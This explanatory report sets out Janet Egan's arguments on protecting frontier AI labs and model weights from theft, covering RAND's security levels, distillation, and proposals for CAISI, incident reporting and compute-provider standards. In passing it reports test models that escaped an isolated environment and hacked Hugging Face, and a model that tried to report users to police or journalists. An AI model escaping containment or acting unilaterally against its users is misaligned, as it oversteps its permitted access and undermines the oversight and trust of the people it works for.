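# Janet Egan on securing frontier AI labs and model weights

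## Who Janet Egan is and what there is to steal from an AI lab

Janet Egan is a researcher on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security, known mainly for her work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. She argues that governments should help protect frontier AI labs, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build the most capable AI models. She makes this argument most fully in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 CNAS report she wrote with Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers. The report covers the risks of AI in general, not only theft.

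Egan came to the subject from government. According to her CNAS staff profile, *Janet Egan*, she was a director in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and her policy work has covered 5G security, cybersecurity, foreign interference, foreign investment and the regulation of critical infrastructure. She also sat on the prime minister's taskforce on critical technologies and was the first director of policy at the Office of Supply Chain Resilience, which looked for weak points in Australia's supply chains. Much of this work dealt with private companies that, much like AI labs, own something that the state depends on and that a foreign government may want to access.

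Her current post is slightly uncertain. In August 2026, Just Security's author page, *Janet Egan*, listed her as senior fellow and deputy director of the CNAS Technology and National Security Program. In September, the staff list beside a colleague's profile, CNAS's *Jacob Stokes*, still included her among the resident experts. By December, her name was missing from the list beside a new report, CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*. She may have left or moved to adjunct status, or the website may have been edited.

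At CNAS she has specialized in computing power, or "compute", meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. CNAS's *AI and Policy, Both Foreign and Domestic* (2026) summarizes an interview recorded in December 2025 in which she described AI as a two-horse race between the United States and China and called compute a practical lever for governing it. Specialized chips, data centers and energy supplies are physical things that a government can regulate, whereas data and algorithms move easily. Building an AI model takes a data center, but the trained model is a file, so it moves easily too.

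### Model weights

A model's weights are a file of numbers. To produce them, developers run enormous quantities of data through a fixed structure, the model's architecture, and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the model makes good predictions. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without its developer.

The research organization RAND (2024) focused its study of lab security on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in training technique. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. Running a finished model cost far less, an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thousand tokens is about 750 words. At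 that price, $78 million would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

A thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. Besides the weights, the thief needs chips to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might be able to work out from the weights. A group with one rack of servers could use a stolen model for a few tasks but could not offer it to millions of customers. Egan's argument about compute therefore seems to apply after a theft as well as before one, though she does not extend it that way in the interview.

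The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A lab that sells access to its model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and close accounts, but it can't do any of this when a stolen copy runs on someone else's machines.

A lab also can't get stolen weights back. Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief can easily make more copies before anyone does. If the weights reach the open internet, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Theft is no longer an issue for these open-weight models, and what matters is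 the decision to publish.

### Other things a spy might want

Weights are only one of a lab's secrets, and in some respects the easiest to guard. RAND put frontier models at terabytes of storage, which makes an unauthorized transfer easier to spot or slow down. Few employees need to read the whole file, since most can work through an interface that doesn't give them access to it.

Unlike model weights, an architecture or a training method is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers and engineers have to know it to do their jobs. A stolen method helps a competitor train its own models, including future ones, but the competitor still has to obtain the chips and the data. Stolen weights can be used immediately but lose value as newer models appear. Training data is less valuable to steal because developers often gather it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers.

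Thieves could also target unreleased models. A lab uses some models internally before, or instead of, selling access to them, and stealing their weights would give a thief something no customer could buy. RAND therefore looked at protection in five settings: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organization's premises. Securing only the servers that customers use leaves most of these settings unprotected.

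Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account while he had ties to technology companies in China. The Justice Department charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. A new indictment in February 2025 raised this to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. A buyer would still have had to build that supercomputer. The case is good evidence that insiders take AI secrets, but much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to take a frontier model.

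Another method, distillation, requires no break-in. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The weights never leave the lab. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that the White House and major American AI companies have accused Chinese firms of doing this covertly. RAND includes distillation among its routes of attack, but securing the weights more tightly does little to prevent it. The relevant defenses are limits on how much one customer can ask and systems that detect suspicious patterns of questions.

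### RAND's security levels

People who discuss lab security often use a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. The scale comes from a RAND study, not from Egan, although one of the study's two peer reviewers, Josh Wallin, worked at CNAS.

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include guessing passwords, bribery, planting a job candidate and military takeover. Experts then helped score how feasible each method was, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for each of five classes of attacker. The scale generally introduces defenses against a method at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that method. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also put in place everything in SL1 and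 SL2.

SL1 should stop amateurs, including more experienced hackers who launch untargeted attacks. It calls for multifactor authentication, a log of who has had access to sensitive material, and some encryption of the weights. Most of this comes with ordinary commercial products. RAND considers it reliable protection against only the most trivial attackers.

SL2 covers professional attackers who look for easy targets and put in moderate effort. A lab at this level keeps weights only on servers, never on employees' laptops, stores its encryption keys in a dedicated management system, and brings in outsiders to test its defenses. SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

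SL3 adds defenses against insiders like Ding, as well as major criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations and industrial spies. The lab tries to reduce the number of people and programs that can access the weights. Authorized staff work through a restricted interface designed to prevent copying, and sensitive actions can require approval from more than one person. Guards sweep the premises for unauthorized devices. The lab has to assume that an attacker already has some access, so it maintains two independent layers of security in case one fails.

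SL4 is the first of RAND's security levels meant to stop routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, the kind that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year. One of its measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy out, which gives the defenders time to notice. Other measures include confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, and a ban on personal devices near the equipment.

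At SL5 the attacker is the same kind of state, but the lab is its top priority. RAND describes dedicated teams that tailor their research to a single organization and may have tools that no defender has seen. SL5 is the hardest level to specify with confidence because states rarely carry out such operations and most never become public. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about states, especially about their stocks of undisclosed software flaws and their ability to read secrets from a machine's stray emissions. RAND thought its assessments were more likely to understate the threat than overstate it, because analysts can count only detected attacks.

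It is harder to say where the labs stand on this scale. RAND called it a challenging and even controversial task to judge which real systems meet which requirements, and it offered its lists of measures as guidance rather than as a certification standard. In 2024 it assessed the industry only in general terms, saying that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would take investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", and that the labs needed to begin at once. It also said the labs' voluntary safety policies tied security to the danger a model posed but did not yet give concrete plans for security measures. That assessment is more than two years old and assigns no company a level, so it is poor evidence of where any lab stands in December 2026.

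The same study's comparison with other organizations has probably held up better. US intelligence agencies judged in 2023 that several foreign services could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. RAND concluded that the requirements and resources in those sectors do not reliably keep foreign states out. Intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security. A lab could match the security practices of a well-run utility or a large technology company and still fall short of SL4.

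### The July 2026 hearing

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026, about the dangers facing the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks, former officials argued that the intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies, Defense One reported. He wanted to rethink counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, because the government no longer holds all the secrets worth stealing.

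H.R. McMaster, national security advisor in Donald Trump's first term, said the effort had fallen behind because the fight against terrorism after 2001 drew away the people and money that might have tracked China's attempts to place spies and researchers inside American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that private companies had become targets and expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies. He also criticized the Trump administration for easing restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, added that many US states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

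These are experienced people, but they were speaking as former officials and in general terms. Defense One's account of the hearing does not describe a particular operation against a lab or a theft of weights. Their more specific complaint was about organization, and it is partly supported by government policy. Recent executive orders on quantum computing directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect that field's research from foreign spying. The White House has told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced American AI models, but by the time of the hearing it had not set up a comparable counterintelligence framework for AI.

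## Egan's case that lab security is a national security matter

Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, describe AI risk as "a public problem in private hands". The government has the duty to protect the country, but private companies build the technology and understand it best. By contrast, government laboratories led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of military research. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, and private companies own almost 94 percent of that share.

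The argument, which CNAS published on November 20, 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI models are gaining abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking and helping people make biological weapons.
2. The companies that build the models don't have enough incentive to manage those risks on the country's behalf.
3. Some of the expertise needed to judge the risks exists only in government.
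4. The government has to see new capabilities early, both to use them for defense and to prepare for their misuse.
5. Broad or badly aimed regulation would slow American companies and help China.
6. The federal government should therefore get better at tracking AI, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents, without imposing sweeping rules.

The first premise rests partly on test results. In one survey, most expert virologists expected that no AI model would outperform a top virology team until after 2030. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Scoring well on a test is far from building a working weapon, but the result came at least five years before most of the surveyed virologists expected it.

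### Applying the argument to theft

Egan and her coauthors do not apply their three reasons for federal action (premises 2 to 4) to a foreign state stealing a model. Readers have to infer how the reasons apply, and some fit better than others.

Egan and colleagues point out that the leading labs' safety policies are voluntary and that keeping to them is getting more expensive. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its models could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, it took three weeks to publish a brief description and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

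That example is about openness, not theft. A lab has a strong commercial reason to keep its weights away from competitors, but that reason is weaker for the thieves that worry governments most. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model in secret takes no customers from the lab, so most of the harm falls on the country. The lab would still pay the full cost of defending against that service, while a rival that spent less on security could release its next model sooner. The incentive premise therefore seems to hold for theft, but only for the harm beyond lost sales.

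The premise about expertise probably carries over best to theft. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, to check whether its models pose nuclear risks. Egan and her coauthors argue that nobody could do this without government expertise. With theft, a lab doesn't know which foreign services are interested in it or what tools they have. Andrew Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described American AI companies as often "relative upstarts who have little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage". A lab can make up for some of that inexperience by hiring security staff, but it would still need a foreign intelligence service, which it can't run itself, to learn about its attackers.

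The closest example of espionage in the CNAS report is a 2023 case in which Chinese state-backed hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud and read US government email. That September, Microsoft published an incorrect explanation of the cause. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated and blamed a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture. The hackers were after email, not AI models, but Microsoft has been a target for much longer than any AI lab and still failed to stop the intrusion or explain it correctly.

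The case does not show that government oversight is reliable. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the board completed only three major investigations and could not force companies to hand over information. Companies became reluctant to cooperate while the board investigated Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into telecommunications networks. The Trump administration had dismissed the board's members by early 2025.

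Without visibility into what an unreleased model can do, officials can't judge how serious its theft would be. Egan and her coauthors observe that once a frontier model has a capability, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models soon have it too. They want the government to use the time in between to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and prepare for biological threats. A thief would get the capability at once, and the government might not know that it no longer had that time to prepare.

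The government would usually depend on the lab to report the theft, and labs that disclose problems can suffer for it. Anthropic drew criticism when it revealed that, in some tests, its Claude Opus 4 model tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behavior in other companies' models. Similarly, a lab that admitted to a break-in might look less secure than a competitor that hadn't noticed one. The reluctance of companies in the Salt Typhoon investigation is some evidence for this worry.

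### Competition with China

Egan's case for acting now depends heavily on competition with China. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times the Chinese figure, and American companies released almost twice as many notable models. Egan and her colleagues think this lead could shrink. They argue that because the Chinese Communist Party faces no democratic checks, it can direct AI development centrally and override domestic rules that get in the way. If the United States alone adopted heavy rules based on speculative risks, it would hold back its own companies but not Chinese ones.

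Egan's later work complicates the point about central direction, since it suggests that such direction can also keep useful hardware from a country's own AI companies. In January 2026, after the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China, she and James Sanders described Beijing's response in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*. Chinese customs officials had reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and the government had told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary.

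Another part of Egan's argument concerns military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy that encourages civilian technology to flow to the armed forces. The CNAS report says the policy "ensures" that AI breakthroughs reach defense applications, a stronger claim than the evidence Egan gives elsewhere supports. She and Sanders cite research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology on companies and institutions that had won more than one AI-related contract from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. This shows that civilian firms sell a good deal of AI to the military, but not that every breakthrough gets there. CNAS also notes that the Pentagon has contracts worth $800 million with four American AI companies, so the line between civilian and military AI is blurring in democracies too.

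If Egan is right about military-civil fusion, it matters less whether a Chinese company or the Chinese state steals a model. A company that took one for commercial reasons might have to share it with the state, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

Egan and her coauthors also observe that the American lead rests largely on closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. They use this point to argue that foreign customers need reasons to trust systems they can't inspect. Although they don't say so, the point bears on theft too, since a rival who copied the weights would gain much of what the secrecy protects.

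Egan writes more about chips than about secrets in her work on China. She and Sanders estimated that the H200 decision would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 of these chips, more than twice what they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026, although they called their production estimate highly uncertain. They thought this was enough computing power to train models at least as good as the best American ones of the time. In December 2025, Egan, Michelle Nie and Autumn Dorsey wrote for CNAS (2025) that China still depended heavily on American and allied suppliers for chipmaking machines. Chinese firms had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading allied suppliers in a year.

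In September 2025, Egan argued in Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* that chip sales would not keep China dependent on American technology, as some supporters of the sales claim. She compared an AI chip to a generator, whose maker has no say over what it powers once the buyer has it. The buyer could therefore use the chip to run a stolen model, though Egan does not mention this possibility.

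### Europe, aviation and nuclear power

Egan wants the government to be more involved in AI but fears that its involvement could cause the United States to lose its lead. She and her coauthors deal with this tension by comparing regulation they think failed with regulation they think worked.

Egan and colleagues use the European Union as their example of failure. European organizations produced just under a fifth of the world's notable AI models in 2021, but only 5.2 percent in 2024. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that the EU's AI Act could reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by 15 percent, or by 30 percent when combined with other European rules. Egan and colleagues add that with fewer strong AI companies, Europe is less able to understand and test the technology. Rules meant to make Europe safer could leave it dependent on foreign suppliers.

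The dates don't fit this story very well. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so the law can't explain much of a decline that began after 2021. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, dates from 2016 and was already in place when Europe's share was still close to a fifth. Egan and her coauthors concede that regulation alone doesn't determine competitiveness, and mention that American employers pay AI researchers more. The European case is a reasonable warning but weak evidence of how much damage any particular rule would do.

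Egan and her coauthors use aviation as their success story, crediting unified federal oversight with making flying safer and more popular. In the early 20th century, airline leaders asked for federal safety rules because they thought official standards would persuade the public to fly. Oversight remained split between several agencies and the military until Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958. In 1978, Congress abolished the separate board that had controlled routes and fares, but the FAA kept its power over safety. Airlines could then compete on price while meeting common safety standards.

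This distinction between controlling a market and setting safety standards is probably the most useful part of the comparison. A rule about how a lab guards its weights would resemble a safety standard because the lab would still decide which models to build and what to charge, though complying could be expensive. Egan and her coauthors admit that aircraft are specialized machines that fail in obvious ways, while AI has many uses and its risks are more speculative. The comparison is also weaker for theft, because plane crashes are widely reported but customers may never learn that someone has stolen a lab's model, so they can't easily reward the labs with better security.

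Nuclear power, by contrast, is a warning against preparing too little. In March 2025, Egan and Cole Salvador wrote in Just Security that a single AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear energy, and that the resulting slowdown could let China "leapfrog the United States". They also wrote that "no single company can handle major AI incidents alone", giving "a sophisticated attack" as one example. A secret theft of a model would not cause a public backlash by itself, but an attack using the stolen model might, if investigators could trace the model back to the lab.

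### Her direct statements on theft and espionage

Egan appears to have published little specifically about the theft of AI models. None of the nine main recommendations in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* sets a security standard for labs or their weights. Egan and colleagues do warn that if someone openly released the weights of a model able to automate catastrophic cyberattacks, "clawing back such capabilities would be virtually impossible". This warning about deliberate publication applies equally to stolen weights.

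They also mention that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency that tests advanced AI models, the job of developing technical standards for highly secure data centers. They welcome CAISI's larger role in general but do not specify what the standards should require.

Egan comes closer to the subject in *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a July 2025 report she wrote alone. It discusses how the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched an OpenAI model within a little more than four months. Many people believed that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's know-how, she wrote, whether through distillation or "informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties". She took this as a sign of how hard it is to stop technical knowledge from spreading and, as in her later interview, called compute easier to control.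 In this passage, she uses leaks from American labs to argue for controlling chips, not for better security at the labs.

In the same report, Egan also wrote that compute providers, the companies that run AI data centers, can help ensure that "sensitive intellectual property is secured". She discussed the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting AI technology, which included security requirements for sending model weights abroad. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, and she urged it to "clarify and set security standards" in whatever came next. She was writing mainly about exporting chips and building data centers overseas, so her recommendation is not a clear call for stronger security at American labs.

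Egan writes directly about Chinese espionage in the report, but as a threat to countries that buy Chinese technology. She uses the precedent of Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied 5G equipment to much of the world before the United States and its allies acted on the security risks. According to Egan, technical analysis then showed that nobody can fully protect a 5G network from the company that supplies it. She expects AI infrastructure to carry even greater risks. Her examples of China acquiring Western technology mostly involve hardware. She cites an estimate that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and reports that Chinese companies offered triple pay to employees of European firms that make chipmaking equipment.

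Her two Just Security articles of 2025 do not discuss stolen weights. According to CNAS's summaries, her Lawfare podcast interviews that year covered the Biden export rule on January 17 (CNAS's *Lawfare Daily*, 2025) and chip sales to China on August 19 (CNAS's *Export Controls*, 2025). CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a September roundup of its work on China, features a CNAS report on Chinese distillation of American models. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum wrote that report, so it is not evidence of Egan's own views.

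## What Egan asks of government and industry

Most of Egan's proposals would help the government learn what is happening inside AI labs and respond when something goes wrong, but few would make a model's weights harder to steal. The main exceptions come from her earlier work on compute providers, which calls more clearly for security standards than *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* does.

### A bigger CAISI

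Egan and colleagues want CAISI to lead the federal government's work on AI risk. Other agencies would keep their own specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons and biology. CAISI would supply AI expertise, test new models and explain the results to the rest of the government.

Some of this work already involves lab security. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, test their models before release. Both companies reported in September 2025 that CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in the defenses meant to stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous answers. Anthropic said the institutes had also helped it strengthen its wider security, monitoring and response procedures. This is the company's own brief account, but it suggests that CAISI can help a lab's security staff as well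 as officials.

CAISI's funding for fiscal 2025 was $10–20 million, according to the CNAS report. The lower figure is what Congress provided. The higher one includes another $10 million promised from a federal technology fund, which CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would normally have to repay. Egan and her coauthors proposed $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing power. They want ten of the staff to be information security specialists but don't say whether these specialists would guard CAISI's own systems or advise the labs.

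CAISI's own security matters because an agency that tests unreleased models and records their weaknesses is worth spying on. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, calls for dedicated high-security computing facilities, with a setup cost of $155–275 million and running costs of $67–155 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

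Congress has not come close to any of these figures. In July 2026, Ruby Scanlon and Egan wrote in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* that CAISI still ran on roughly $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for the British institute. IFP has suggested that the executive branch could close part of the gap itself by reallocating NIST's existing funds. Even the full $59.2 million might not solve the hiring problem, because Egan's budget assumes salaries of $190,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team.

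CAISI also made new testing agreements in May 2026. Six months earlier, Egan and her coauthors had described cooperation as uneven, because OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave early access but it was unclear how much Google and xAI shared. Further agreements could make cooperation more even, but testing what a model can do is different from checking how well the lab guards it.

### Whistleblowers and mandatory reporting

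Lab employees may know about a security problem long before officials do. Egan and colleagues want Congress to protect employees who speak up, because existing whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and leaving a model poorly guarded may not be illegal. In 2024, anonymous OpenAI employees told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts required staff to tell the company about contact with regulators. OpenAI released former employees from such agreements after public criticism.

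Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI. Egan and her coauthors support the bill but don't mention that clause, even though it makes the bill more directly relevant to stolen weights than most of the measures they support. The bill had not moved beyond committee by November 2025.

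In the same report, they asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary cooperation failed. They did not define what would count as failure. One possible legal basis was section 705 of the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. This section lets the president order studies of an industry and subpoena information from companies for national defense. The government carried out 17 such studies between 2018 and 2024.

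In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the same power to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government who held the models' weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, so there is a precedent for using section 705 to ask about theft. Critics objected that Biden was stretching a defense law to regulate private industry in peacetime, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The authority expired that September and Congress had not renewed it by November 1, so a plan that relied on section 705 would have needed Congress to act first.

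In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Writing for CNAS, Scanlon and Egan then called for mandatory incident reporting, which Egan had earlier supported only as a fallback. They also wanted labs to report on their internal security practices and monitoring systems. They were concerned about models acting against their developers' wishes, but a lab that can't see what its models are doing on its network may also miss an intruder. They pointed to the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced on June 25, as a way to require such disclosures.

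### The federal measures of June 2026

By then, a June executive order from the Trump administration had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

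The order resembles the voluntary early access that Egan had supported, but the action against Anthropic went well beyond it. There is no evidence that her work caused either. Her November 2025 report warned that existing policy lacked ways to act quickly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. The Anthropic case suggests that officials already had at least one such power, although withdrawing a model from customers does not protect the copy on the lab's servers.

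Scanlon and Egan asked the White House to extend the oversight framework of Executive Order 14409, apparently the June order, to powerful models that labs use only internally. The extension would also matter for theft, since unreleased models are an obvious target. It is hard to tell how much the framework deals with security. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose details.

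### Sharing threats and rehearsing a response

In the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, utilities and other industries already have such centers, where members voluntarily share information about cyberattacks with one another and the government. The plan described the new center as a forum for critical infrastructure sectors. Egan and colleagues want AI companies to belong as well, partly because many have little experience working with government.

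For lab security, the benefit would be early warning. If one lab found that hackers had entered through a flaw in widely used software, the others could check their own systems the same day. This should work best against attackers who reuse their methods, and less well against the tailored state operations that define RAND's SL5.

It is unclear how far the AI-ISAC has progressed. In November 2025, Egan was still urging DHS to get it running quickly, and her July 2026 article with Scanlon doesn't mention the center, even though it discusses information sharing at some length. The omission is weak evidence that the AI-ISAC had not yet become an important channel.

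Egan and her coauthors also want AI companies to help rewrite the incident response playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS. The playbooks give federal agencies step-by-step instructions for dealing with a cyberattack or a newly discovered software flaw. The authors expect AI companies and compute providers to be among the first to notice an AI incident. They want the new playbooks to define "AI incident" and to distinguish between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures of the AI itself. Stealing weights would presumably count as an attack on an AI system.

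Rehearsals would then test whether the playbooks worked. CISA ran two AI exercises in 2024, the first of which included OpenAI, Microsoft, the FBI and the National Security Agency. Egan and her colleagues want more of these exercises, including adversarial ones that would test how ready AI companies are for national security threats, much as regulators stress test banks. Of the CNAS report's proposals, this one comes closest to an outside check on a lab's defenses, although its stated aim is to test how the company responds, not how hard the company is to break into.

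A new AI Security Review Board would investigate serious incidents. Unlike the disbanded Cyber Safety Review Board, it would have full-time members and the power to subpoena companies. Companies that cooperated would get some protection from liability.

### Compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which Egan wrote with seven coauthors, contains her most direct discussion of stolen weights. It explains that a lab renting computing power shares responsibility for security with the provider, and that neither can make up for weak security at the other. The provider usually looks after the building, the hardware and the network. The lab decides which employees can reach the model, trains its staff and protects its own data.

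The paper concludes that if frontier developers and providers follow the best industry practice, they can probably stop most opportunistic attackers but are "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hacking groups. It recommends requiring strong cybersecurity of frontier developers and suggests that regulators set tougher standards for any provider able to train a frontier model. Existing rules for health records and defense data offer a precedent. The government could enforce the standards by requiring providers to register, or by making compliance a condition of a license to buy AI chips.

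This proposal is the clearest support for binding security rules in Egan's work. However, the paper states that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it, and Egan's later CNAS recommendations do not repeat the proposal.

Physical access is one reason to include providers in any standard. According to an article in Lawfare, companies often rent racks of servers in the same building, an arrangement called colocation that accounts for roughly a fifth of global computing power. A spy could pose as a customer and plant a device near another tenant's machines, and a lab might not know who its neighbors were.

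*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that compute providers verify who their customers are, an idea borrowed from banking, where the law requires it. A provider would check the identity and ultimate owners of any customer whose use of computing power approached the amount needed to train a frontier model, and would report high-risk customers to the government. It would need a license to provide computing power above that threshold to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organizations.

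The scheme was meant to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying certain chips but not from renting them over the internet. Renting leaves the government more control than exporting does, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time. Egan and Heim added that if Washington made the labs' voluntary security commitments compulsory, providers could check that a lab complied before giving it access. They also cited banking as a warning, because few institutions obeyed the reporting rules until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

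The scheme would do little about a stolen model because it covers training, which a thief can skip. Egan and Heim explicitly left the computing power used to run finished models for later work. Providers can probably tell whether a customer is running a large model, as Heim and colleagues found, but they can't identify which model without looking at the customer's confidential code or data.

In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan says the most advanced training should stay in the United States and its closest allies, while American companies build less powerful data centers elsewhere. She supported the May 2025 partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, on condition that the data centers were secure. She noted that officials were still working out the security measures. Exporting AI infrastructure,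 as Egan prefers, makes the missing standards more urgent, because each foreign site that runs an American model is another place from which someone could copy it.

### An illustration: a state copies a lab's weights

In a hypothetical case, an American lab notices that a server holding an unreleased model has been sending out unusual amounts of data for three weeks. Its engineers suspect a foreign intelligence service, but they can't prove that anyone copied the whole file.

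A lab that notices its weights have been stolen is lucky. OpenAI apparently did not know that its models had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly. When weights are stolen, there may be no outside victim to report it. The compute provider might help trace the data, since providers already log network activity and where users connect from. An American intelligence agency might also spot a copy of the model in use abroad. The AI Action Plan directs agencies to share intelligence about foreign AI projects with one another, but Egan and colleagues do not propose a duty to warn the lab.

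The lab's executives must then decide whom to tell. They could call the FBI, CISA or CAISI, or alert other companies through the AI-ISAC if it is running. Egan's updated playbooks are meant to clarify these roles, though she and her coauthors don't say which agency a lab should call first. It is also unclear whether the lab has to tell anyone. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The mandatory federal reporting that Scanlon and Egan proposed could fill this gap if it covered suspected thefts as well as confirmed ones.

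A company's lawyers may advise it not to share information with the government. Egan and her coauthors mention a frontier developer that reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on testing for weapons risks, because of possible liability and regulation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to ease such fears. Officials can't release information that a company shares with DHS under the act or use it to regulate that company, and opponents in a lawsuit can't obtain it.

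That law lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026. It was probably in force again by July, when Scanlon and Egan suggested expanding it to cover AI risks explicitly. A lab that suspected a theft in December 2026 would need to check whether the protection still applied. The older Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers similar protection, but an AI lab may not qualify as critical infrastructure. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposed making AI data centers a separate critical infrastructure sector with federal security baselines.

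If the lab does come forward, CAISI could test the original model to estimate what the thief can now do. Egan and her coauthors also want a permanent group, led by the White House science office and the National Security Council, to work out in advance which legal powers fit which AI emergency. After a theft, officials might warn power companies and hospitals to prepare for new kinds of cyberattack, and the president could declare a national emergency and sanction the foreign organizations involved. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix a security flaw within days, but it has no such power over a private lab.

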